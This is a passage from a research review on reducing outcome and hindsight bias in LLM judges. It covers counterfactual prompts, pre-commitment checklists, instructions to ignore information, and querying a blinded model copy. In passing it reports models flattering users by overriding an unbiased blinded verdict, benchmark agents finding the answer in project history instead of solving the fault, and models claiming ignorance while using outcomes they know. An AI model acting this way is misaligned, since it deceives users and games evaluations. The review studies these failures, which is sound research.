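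If this carries over to judging, a model could write three sensible alternatives that have nothing to do with why its score changed, and the bias would remain. For example, a model told about an outage might describe a release with lighter traffic, when its score actually fell because it had started to judge the developer's testing as inadequate.

To find the real reasons for a judge's scores, a user could have it score the same decision several times after a good result and several times after a bad one, then compare the explanations. If doubts about testing appear only after failures, a prompt could ask whether the testing was adequate on the evidence available before the release. Comparing the explanations in pairs takes more computation than a single prompt, since nine runs make 36 pairs, but a user would need to do it only while designing the prompt.

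## Prompts that make a model argue against its own judgment

No published experiment appears to have compared a model judge's outcome or hindsight bias with and without a prompt that asks for alternatives. Some of the nearest studies tell a model to look for reasons it could be wrong but measure something else, and others measure shifts in judgment but don't ask for alternatives.

The software dilemmas of Sovrano and colleagues come closest to this report's question, because some of them reveal a bad outcome and one of the prompts told the model to explain "why your decision might be biased". That prompt made almost no difference across all eight biases. But the model had to look for a flaw in its reasoning rather than another way the release could have gone, so asking for alternative outcomes might still help.

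Nakayashiki measured the effect of luck on current models and found that the effect of one instruction varied between them. The instruction added three sentences to the standard prompt about judging a decision only on what was known beforehand. With the standard prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the worse tool in 12.5% of cases after the better one failed by chance. With the added sentences, it never did. Mistral Large 4 picked the worse tool in 16.9% of cases with the standard prompt and 18.4% with the added sentences. The effect of an alternative-generation prompt could vary as much, so success on one model would be weak evidence about another.

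A prompt can also reduce one bias while worsening another. In *CogBias* (2026), debiasing instructions raised three models' average accuracy by 7.7 points on tests of the illusion of control (overestimating one's influence over events) but lowered it by 13.4 points on tests of the halo effect. Many model judges rate several qualities at once, which exposes them to the halo effect.

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested a remedy called "consider-the-alternative", in which the alternatives were other decisions, not other outcomes. ChatGPT accepted or rejected all six coin tosses in one answer instead of judging them one at a time. The loss aversion it had learned from its training text then appeared only when the possible gain and loss were equal. A model acting as a judge could similarly score the same decision with a good and a bad result side by side, as Kneer and Skoczeń's readers did with the two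 farmers.

### Asking "could you be wrong?"

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, tested the prompt "Could you be wrong?" on ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o, after it had answered a question.

| Task | First answer | What the follow-up question added |
|---|---|---|
| Match words such as "home" and "salary" to Sara or John | Gave Sara all seven words about home and family, and John all seven about work | Said that it had followed gender stereotypes, and offered to revise the list |
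| Say who is most likely to have Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder, an invented disease | Picked one of four people, although "I don't know" was an option | Noted that the disease seemed to be fictional, and gave other reasons for doubt |
| Describe the "too much choice" effect, in which more options make people less likely to choose | Explained the effect and the evidence for it | Raised the controversy over whether the effect is real |

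Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and got comparable results with three other models. The later answers contain useful information missing from the first ones, such as a meta-analysis of 50 experiments that put the average size of the "too much choice" effect close to zero.

These are lists of doubts, though, and Hills did not measure whether any judgment changed. ChatGPT offered to revise the word list, but the published exchange ends there. All three first answers also had a known fault. If ChatGPT says it could be wrong even after a sound answer, that doesn't help a user tell good answers from bad ones. Hills did not compare the question with a neutral one such as "Can you say more?", which might have brought out the same facts.

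The human research that Hills cited had both missing pieces, a first estimate and a control group. Herzog and Hertwig asked people to estimate a fact, consider how that estimate might be wrong, and then estimate again. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy about ten times as much as it did for people who simply estimated twice. A similar test of a judge would collect a score before and after the question, and compare the change with that of a judge that simply scored twice.

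For outcome bias, the question is also too general, because it doesn't specify which kind of error the judge should look for. A judge that marked down a sound decision because an outage followed could reply that it was too lenient.

### Testing a guess by trying to break it

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) did measure performance. It adapted a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people had to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by proposing their own sets and learning whether each one fitted the rule.

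In one example, the rule is that all three numbers must be even. A model that doesn't know the rule learns that 12, −36, −36 fits it, and guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. If the model tests 2, 4, 4, it gets a yes and keeps its guess. Testing 2, 4, 6, which contradicts the guess, also gets a yes and so shows that the guess is wrong.

Each model played 80 games of 45 turns, stating its current guess before every test. Jhaveri and colleagues scored confirmation bias as

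I:C = tests that contradict the current guess / tests that fit it,

counting only the turns up to the first correct guess. A lower number means more bias. In Wason's study, people whose first announced rule was right had averaged 1.79, and the others 0.24. The measure has a known weakness, which is that a test that fits the guess can still refute it if the real rule is narrower. Jhaveri and colleagues used mostly broad rules for this reason.

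They tried two prompts from research on people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick one feature of the example, imagine a set that is opposite in that respect, and test it. Dual-Goal asks for two rules, one for sets labeled DAX and one for all other sets, labeled MED. The feedback is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no, so a set that breaks the original rule is an example of MED and no longer looks like a failure.

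| Model | Games solved, ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With reasoning before each answer** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% |
| **Without reasoning** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 6% | 8% |
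| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 14% |

Jhaveri and colleagues report an average improvement from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the six configurations that reasoned first. In the other five, the average rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites and fell to 13% with Dual-Goal. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained about four games out of 80, so a current model might gain little.

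Both prompts usually made models propose more contradicting tests. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's ratio of contradicting to fitting tests rose from 0.14 to 0.54 with Think-in-Opposites and 0.77 with Dual-Goal. But in QwQ-32B, Think-in-Opposites raised the success rate by 9 points while the ratio barely changed (0.36 to 0.37), so less confirmation bias may not explain the whole improvement.

The result shows that a prompt designed for people can change how a model looks for evidence, but a judge works from a fixed record. In the rule game, the model gets a true answer to every test, and that answer can refute its guess. A judge that imagines how a failed release could have gone well gets no such answer. It has to decide for itself how plausible its story is, and knowing the result may influence that decision. The prompts may therefore help in the game because they lead the model to new facts,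 which a judge can't obtain.

Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the tests it had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, so that it would no longer need the prompt. They then gave it competition mathematics problems, told it whenever its answer was wrong, and let it retry up to five times. The trained version solved 60% of the problems in one set, compared with 33% for the untrained version. Since the model was challenged only when it was wrong, the result doesn't show whether training also made it more likely to abandon correct answers.

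### Writing a judgment down before the challenge

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, studied that error in agents that finish a piece of work and then receive a complaint from a user. If the complaint is mistaken and the agent breaks something that was correct, Bui calls this a false reversal. Bui compares the complaint to a bad outcome, because knowing about either makes it hard for people to recall how strong the evidence looked beforehand.

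The remedy has three steps:

1. Before reading the user's reply, the agent writes a private checklist of the main claims its work depends on. Each claim has a probability of being correct and the evidence for it, such as a passing test.
2. When the reply arrives, the agent works out which claims it concerns and updates only those.
3. The agent changes the work only where the updated probability is below 0.5. If the complaint names no specific fault and all the claims are strong, it asks the user what is wrong.

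Bui tested five Gemini models. When reviewing code changes, agents reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments in response to a complaint that named no failing case, but only 0.02% when they had written a checklist first.

Bui tested which part of the method matters using 15 correct reports and calculations, each paired with a mistaken complaint. Five models each reviewed all 15, for 75 trials in total. One comparison varied when the agent wrote the checklist and whether the checklist included probabilities. A separate comparison removed parts of the method.

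| What the agent had | False reversals, first comparison | False reversals, second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 41 of 75 | 35 of 75 |
| A placebo instruction of similar length | | 28 of 75 |
| The checklist, written after the complaint | 34 of 75 | |
| The checklist without probabilities, written before | 32 of 75 | |
| Only an instruction to stand firm unless the reply gives new evidence | | 4 of 75 |
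| The full method | 9 of 75 | 0 of 75 |

Bui concludes that the checklist and the rule are both necessary, and that the agent must write the checklist before it reads the complaint. The first comparison supports the timing claim, since the same checklist did little when the agent wrote it afterwards. But in the second comparison, an instruction to stand firm prevented nearly all the false reversals on this task without a checklist.

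The two results are compatible because the late checklist let the model change any claim whose probability was below 0.5, while the instruction to stand firm did not. By the time the model used the checklist, the complaint had already lowered the probabilities. On difficult exam questions, the checklist also helped the weakest model, whose false reversals fell from 70.9% to 29.1% with the instruction alone and to 3.6% with the full method.

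An agent that never changes its answer would make no false reversals, so Bui also measured how often agents accepted valid corrections. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers kept and the share of wrong answers fixed. On exam questions where the user gave a specific hint, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71.6% with nothing added, 78.8% with the instruction to stand firm and 79.0% with the full method. The most insistent of several prompts to resist criticism also produced a score of 79.0%. On SycEval, another set of questions, the full method lowered balanced accuracy in four of the five models. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 77.4% to 70.2% because the model also rejected more valid corrections.

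The method protects a judgment the agent has already made and doesn't ask for alternatives, whereas a prompt that asks for them is meant to correct a judgment after the result is known. Also, because a failed test provides a good deal of evidence and a vague complaint almost none, a judge that resisted both equally would sometimes be wrong.

In a variant with no user, which is closer to self-criticism, the model drafts an answer, lists the claims that must all be true for the answer to be right, and rechecks the least certain one before submitting. This raised accuracy by 1.0 to 5.0 points in four models on 500 difficult exam questions. The model changes its draft only if it finds a definite error, so this is a narrower task than imagining how the opposite answer could be right.

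### Criminal cases with the evidence in a different order

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in the role of a judge. The models read six simplified Polish criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. Each case had one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. The order of the two parts varied, but this should not have affected the rating because the evidence was the same.

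Both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last. The difference was about 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. In an earlier study of people, including judges and prosecutors, it was 1.3. A similar effect could add to outcome bias, because the result often comes at the end of the record a model judge reads.

The researchers then changed the general instructions in three ways, running 720 trials per model for each version.

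| Instruction | Change in GPT-4o's order effect | Change in GPT-5.2's order effect |
|---|---|---|
| Act as an impartial legal expert | −0.19 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Take time and reason carefully | −0.32 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Be ready to justify the judgment from details of the case | −0.16 (not significant) | +0.39 |

Asking for careful reasoning reduced GPT-4o's order effect by about a fifth but did not change GPT-5.2's. Asking the model to be ready with a justification roughly doubled the effect in GPT-5.2. A prompt tuned on GPT-4o would have been useless or harmful on GPT-5.2.

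None of these prompts asked for another verdict or another explanation of the evidence. The model had to reply with only a number, so it could not write out its reasons in the answer. Bessis and colleagues left out step-by-step reasoning because they were also testing the effect of an extra step.

That extra step was a first guilt rating halfway through the case. It raised GPT-4o's final ratings whichever order the evidence came in. In GPT-5.2, it increased the order effect from about 0.2 points to 0.6, so an early rating gave the later evidence more influence. Bui's agents kept their early judgments, but they had also recorded their reasons and had a rule for using them. Asking a judge for a score before it sees the result may not keep the result from changing that score unless the prompt also includes instructions for using it.

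### Why such a prompt might change a score

If an alternative-generation prompt did bring a judge's informed scores closer to its blind ones, there would be at least four possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Control that would detect it | Use in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| The alternatives add relevant considerations | Replace them with alternatives written for a different case | Nobody has done this with alternatives, but Nakayashiki swapped lessons |
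| The model reasons for longer | Ask for a response of equal length without alternatives | Bui matched the length of the prompt, and Jhaveri and colleagues counted the words produced |
| The model takes the prompt as a hint to change its answer | Express doubt without asking for any reasons | Bui used bare complaints |
| The model becomes less confident about everything | Compare the change on sound and faulty judgments | Bui did, but Hills used only faulty answers |

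People who recommend the technique think it works by raising **new considerations**. Nakayashiki's experiment shows how to test this explanation. After the same chance failure, fresh sessions picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they had read a lesson written after a failure, but in only 0.4% when they had read one written after a success. The lesson's content mattered, not just its presence. If alternatives from an unrelated case reduced a judge's bias as much as relevant ones, their content could not be the reason.

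The evidence that longer reasoning by itself reduces bias is weak. In the rule game, turning on reasoning helped the Qwen3 models solve more games but lowered their share of contradicting tests. Dual-Goal raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 34% to 58% but increased its output per turn by only 1%, so length can't explain that gain. Qwen3-8B wrote almost twice as much with the same prompt, so length could explain part of its improvement. DeepSeek R1 Distill, the one model of the six trained to reason at length, was the most biased in the software dilemmas. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the effect of an earlier mark on GPT-4.1's scores for a summary. However, Bui's placebo prevented a few false reversals, and it matched only the length of the instructions, not the length of the response.

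A user who asks "could you be wrong?" may seem to be hinting that the answer is wrong. Bui found that a complaint with no reasons can be enough to make a model reverse a correct judgment. Jhaveri and colleagues avoided part of this problem by prompting the model before its first guess, when it had no answer to retract. A judge could also be asked for alternative outcomes before it gives any score, but asking how a failed release could have gone well might still suggest that the user wants a higher score. To check for this, an experimenter could include careless decisions that failed. If the prompt raises their scores above those given blind to the outcome, the judge has become lenient.

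In Bui's code reviews, a bare complaint lowered confidence by about the same amount whether the work was right or wrong. Some prompts lower confidence by design. The prompt for exam questions, for example, told the model to multiply the probabilities of its claims, so three claims at 0.80, 0.75 and 0.80 gave a final confidence of 48%. It also capped confidence at 80% if any claim was uncertain. The models had been overconfident, so their stated confidence became more accurate, but this arithmetic alone could have produced much of the improvement.

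General doubt would push a judge's scores toward the middle, which could look like a reduction in outcome bias. Suppose a judge gives a sound decision 8 and a careless one 4 without seeing the outcomes, but 6 and 2 after learning that both failed. With the prompt, it gives them 6.5 and 5.5 after the same failures. The average is back to 6, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that the prompt had worked. But the judge now barely distinguishes the two decisions, because the difference between their scores has shrunk from 4 points to 1.

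## Hiding the result: asking a blinded copy of the model

An alternative-generation prompt is meant to counter the result's influence while leaving the result in the judge's input. A simpler remedy is to remove the result and run the judge again. Christian and Mazor tested this remedy on a person's race and gender, and on which side of a dispute the user was on, but not on outcomes. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. Newer models have since replaced both.

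### The true answer to "what would you have said?"

Researchers can compare managers who know a job candidate's race with managers who don't, but this comparison shows only the average bias, not whether a particular decision was biased. With a language model, a blinded run shows what the same model would have decided in each case without the hidden information.

Christian and Mazor used 65 scenarios that each call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. A yes is always good for the person. They adapted the scenarios from an older dataset in which a language model had written each version separately, so a 60-year-old army recruit was "young" in some versions and "elderly" in others, depending on race and gender. To avoid such inconsistencies, they used fixed templates. Filling these in with two genders and four races gave 520 prompts, and another 65 left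 out race and gender and called the person "they".

The models answered in one word, and the researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in logits. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds, so 50% is 0 logits and 73% is about 1. A difference of 3.85 logits multiplies the odds by 47, which takes a model from 50% to 98%. Near the extremes, the same difference only takes it from 99.3% to 99.99%, so a large difference in logits doesn't always mean a different answer.

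### Instructions moved the answers further from the blind ones

The table gives the distance from the blind score, averaged over the 520 prompts.

| What the prompt added | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| "Do not discriminate based on race or gender" | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore instruction | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| As-if-unknown instruction | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| A redacted copy of the text, in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

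Every addition increased the distance in both models, and the as-if-unknown instruction, the most direct request for the blind answer, increased it most. That instruction made the models much more likely to answer yes, particularly where they had answered no when blind, so the extra distance came partly from changed answers and not only from greater confidence in the same ones.

The differences between groups mostly shrank. With the first three instructions, both models still favoured Black people, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of them. With the redacted text, the researchers could no longer detect any effect of race or gender. The redacted text therefore did best of the four on differences between groups, the equivalent of the outcome gap, but GPT-4.1's answers were nearly twice as far from its blind ones as with no remedy. This can happen because a prompt can shift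 the answers for every group together.

In some scenarios, an instruction reversed the bias. When deciding whether an applicant should get a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits with no added instruction, but favoured women by 1.95 logits when the prompt asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender.

Redacting the text also failed. The researchers asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race and gender, inserted a correct rewrite as its reply, and told it to imagine that it had never seen the original. But the original was still in the conversation, where it could influence the answer. A user who pastes in a full incident report and then a version without the outcome would be using the same method.

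Two features of the experiment may have made the instructions look worse than they are. The blind baseline used the plain question without the instructions, so an instruction that made a model say yes more readily regardless of the information it was given would increase the distance from the baseline, even if race and gender had no influence. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, whereas most current judges reason before they answer.

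### Calling a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor then gave each model a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh run of the same model and returns its answer. The model writes the prompt, so it can leave out the biasing fact. The table shows how often the models used the tool without being told to.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Do not discriminate | 0% | 1% |
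| Ignore race and gender | 24% | 30% |
| As-if-unknown instruction | 35% | 8% |

Even when the instruction essentially described what the tool does, the models usually answered without calling it. When they did call it, they didn't always redact fully. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but it left in "he" or "she" in 33% of its calls under the ignore instruction. Qwen did so in 78%. Sometimes a model sent the scenario but left out the question, as though the copy could read the earlier conversation.

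The researchers therefore wrote correct redactions themselves and measured whether the models would defer to the copy's answer. They calculated the final answer from three probabilities. For example, suppose the copy says yes with probability 0.8. After reading a yes from the copy, the original model says yes with probability 0.95, and after reading a no, it says yes with probability 0.10. The final probability of a yes is then

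0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78,

which is close to the copy's 0.8. Both models deferred nearly all the time. With all three instructions, their answers ended up closer to the blind ones than when the prompt added nothing, and the researchers found no significant bias for or against any group.

Deference matters only if the original model makes the final judgment. Using the copy's answer directly avoids this problem and takes one model run instead of two or three.

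### Overriding the copy in the user's favour

The second experiment used 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over whether to wash the dishes right after a meal or leave them to soak. Each prompt contained both people's accounts, labelled as the user's and the other person's, and asked which side the model would take. The researchers swapped the labels and the order but kept the wording of both accounts the same.

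GPT-4.1's support for a position was 9.34 logits higher on average when that position was the user's, and Qwen's was 16.10 higher. No instruction removed this effect. Qwen's difference stayed above 11 logits with every instruction. Two of the instructions reduced GPT-4.1's difference to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits, but telling it not to be sycophantic reversed the effect, making its support 5.94 logits higher when the position was the other person's.

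In the blinded version, the sides belonged to "Person D" and "Person Q". Qwen adopted the copy's verdict in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%, so both became much less sycophantic. A significant preference for the user remained because both models accepted the copy's verdict more often when it favoured the user. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't. The paper gives 94% and 89% for Qwen, which can't both be right if the overall rate was 85%, but the difference is in the same direction.

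Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they sided with the user despite having seen the blinded copy's unbiased verdict. That may be too strong, because a model that gives some weight to the copy's verdict and some to pleasing the user would show the same pattern, and one-word answers can't show whether it noticed the conflict. The method does record every case in which a model overrode the copy's verdict.

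Such a record would be just as useful for detecting outcome bias. Suppose the copy rates a decision 6 without knowing how it turned out, and the original judge keeps the 6 when the release went well but lowers it to 4 when the release failed. If an experimenter assigned the results at random, more overrides after failures than after successes would be direct evidence of outcome bias, unless the judge could learn something about the decision from the failure.

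### Does this carry over to outcomes?

Nobody appears to have tested a blinded copy on outcome or hindsight bias, so applying these findings to these biases is an inference. The inference about the copy itself is fairly safe, because a fact that is absent from a model's input and unknown to it can't affect its answer, whether the fact is a person's gender or a failed release. Results may even be easier to remove than gender, since a result often takes up one line at the end of a record, while pronouns throughout the record reveal gender.

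Studies of labels and verdicts, which are closer to outcomes than race is, had similar results. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models score sets of story constraints that the models had selected. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, their preference for their own work disappeared. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, the judge scored the database migration 0.70 after reading a false expert note about it and 0.99 without the note. The warning that Kapetanovic and colleagues tried on GPT-4.1 didn't reduce the effect of an earlier mark on a summary, much as the ignore instruction failed here.

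The findings about instructions are harder to transfer. Developers train models to avoid discrimination, so any mention of race may set off a correction that a mention of an outage would not. Jhang's experiment also suggests that instructions don't always fail. When told to ignore the outcome, most of the models, including all four current commercial configurations, gave estimates that averaged within a few points of their blind forecasts. But the redacted text in the race and gender experiment also looked successful on average, so the two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to.

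The informed judge's deference to its blinded copy is the most doubtful part of this method. A person's race is irrelevant to whether they should get a loan, so a model has no good reason to overrule a copy that doesn't know it. But a failed test can be a good reason to overrule the copy, so an informed judge might do so more often when the missing fact is a result, and some of those overrides would be correct.

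### Case texts that already contain the result

Deleting the sentence that states a result doesn't help if the result also shaped the rest of the text, as may have happened in the hospital summaries that Zhu and colleagues audited. Four models' diagnoses were 14.2 percentage points more accurate with those summaries than with texts based on arrival records, and 19.8 points more accurate with the history section of the hospital's discharge notes. In a preregistered repeat with 1,091 other patients, the gains were 11.1 and 18.1 points. Rewriting the arrival text in the summaries' narrative style added only 1.5 points, so style does not explain the difference.

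Benchmark builders try to hide the answer. A filter rejected 34.6% of the summaries because they stated the diagnosis, but 46.9% of the summaries that passed still contained a diagnostic term. Deleting such terms did not narrow the gap.

The audit also found that replacing diagnostic terms with a placeholder made a simple text classifier better at finding the diagnosis, at 52.5% compared with 49.1% for the unaltered summaries. Deleting the terms had no such effect. A marker such as "[result removed]" in a judge's input could likewise suggest that the hidden result was a failure.

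*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) shows more directly that the choice of facts can give away an answer. GPT-5.5 collected facts about 181 patients in two ways. In one, it requested facts one at a time without knowing what it would find. In the other, it read the whole case, without the official diagnosis, and picked the most useful facts. A fresh run then made a diagnosis from the collected facts alone. After three requests, it was right in 33.1% of cases with the requested facts and 73.5% with the picked facts. Many requests had returned nothing new, so Ling also compared equal numbers of facts, and accuracy with the picked facts was still 63.0%.

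All of these facts were in the patients' records, but the model's choice of which ones to pick accounted for about 30 percentage points. Someone writing an incident report after an outage makes the same kind of choice. They will mention the skipped test that turned out to matter and leave out the ten that didn't. A judge who reads the report without its last paragraph may still conclude that the developer was careless. It is safer to give the judge the messages, logs and test reports that the developer had at the time.

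A blinded copy with tools can also look up the result. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), agents had to diagnose old faults in distributed systems, which are software that runs on several machines at once. Some agents instead found the later fix in the project's history. Their working folders had the original fault report's number in their names, which the agents could search for. Removing the later history cut the share of GPT-5.4's attempts with signs of a leaked answer from 28.3% to 1.1%.

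### Results the model knows from training

A blinded copy has the same training as the original, and that training may have included the outcome of a well-known event even if the prompt leaves it out.

Forecasting researchers have tried to solve this with a form of the as-if-unknown instruction. They tell a model to use only what was known before a certain date, then ask about an event it has probably read about. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 of the questions became known before any model's training ended, and the answers to the other 276 became known after every model's training had ended. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both sets.

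The models did much better on questions whose answers they could have learned. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, with 91% closed for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because elections and wars get more coverage. One question asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash was supposed to know nothing after 1 January of that year, but it answered 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified.

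Two checks count against the explanation that the later questions were harder. Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets. The researchers also compared two models on questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ended but after GPT-5.1's did. DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204 (lower is better). On questions whose outcomes neither model could have learned in training, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

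Once the date instruction was in place, asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the scores only a little. The three models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap (0.097) than the other six (0.067), but 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the date. A user who checks a judge's reasoning for signs that it knows the result will therefore miss most cases in which it does.

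Asking the model whether it knows something is no better. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models play survey respondents who had never heard of certain real products and organisations. The simulated respondents always said no when asked whether they knew an item. But they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than invented items with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. Some of that difference could come from the names, which were imperfectly matched. The effect is small, but it appeared in recent models that had been told outright that the respondent didn't know the item.

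A date can be enough to make a model recall a result. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly American economic data from 2005 onwards, as published at the time, and asked for predictions. Jia measured how much more often each model predicted a fall in crisis months, such as those of autumn 2008, than in calm ones. Adding only the date to the data increased this difference in all six models from 2026, in four of the five from 2025, and in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. When Jia put false dates on the data, predictions of a fall followed those dates. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the months into crisis and calm by their false dates than by their true ones.

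The prompt for a blinded copy should therefore leave out unnecessary dates and other details that identify the event. In GPT-5.4-mini, those other details had a larger effect than the date (19.4 points compared with 14.4). As Jia points out, though, masking removes the trigger but not the model's knowledge, and a model may still recognise the period from the figures.

Using events that happened after the model's training is more reliable. Jia estimated when each model's knowledge of outcomes ended and compared this with the developer's stated cutoff date, where there was one. Knowledge ended before the stated date in five of seven models, by as much as eight months, matched it in one, and lasted a month past it in another. A small margin after the stated date should usually be enough. The problem is therefore manageable for a company judging its own recent decisions, since no model has been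 trained on them. For a well-known event, the user can use an older model, which is no longer a copy of the judge, or fall back on a prompt.

### Questions that need the result

Blinding can also remove information the judge needs. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied the information given to judges that checked a text for errors. In one case, an assistant was asked to use three passages to answer how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and it replied that the passages didn't give the cost. A judge given only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them included a price per square foot.

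On a larger set of such checks, three judges had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source material, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost more than ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the source it did worse than any of the three did with it. But adding a correct reference summary to a news article undid 82% of the precision gained from the article, apparently because many different summaries can be good.

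The material in that study was what the text had to respect, not a later result, so the lesson for judging decisions is that a blinded copy needs everything the decider knew. If a developer read a failed test report and approved the release anyway, the report must stay in, and only what happened after the approval should be removed. The same applies within an agent's record. An agent that runs a draft test, sees it fail and corrects it has shown some skill at recovering from errors, and a judge can't assess that skill if the record omits every result.

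Other questions are about the result itself, such as whether a program works or whether a company should now withdraw it. In the regression-test study, judges who weren't shown the verdict were worse at identifying the tests that worked. A user who needs both kinds of answer can use separate runs, asking a blinded copy whether the approval was reasonable and an informed judge whether to withdraw the program. If one run has to answer both, its input will include the result when the judge rates the approval.
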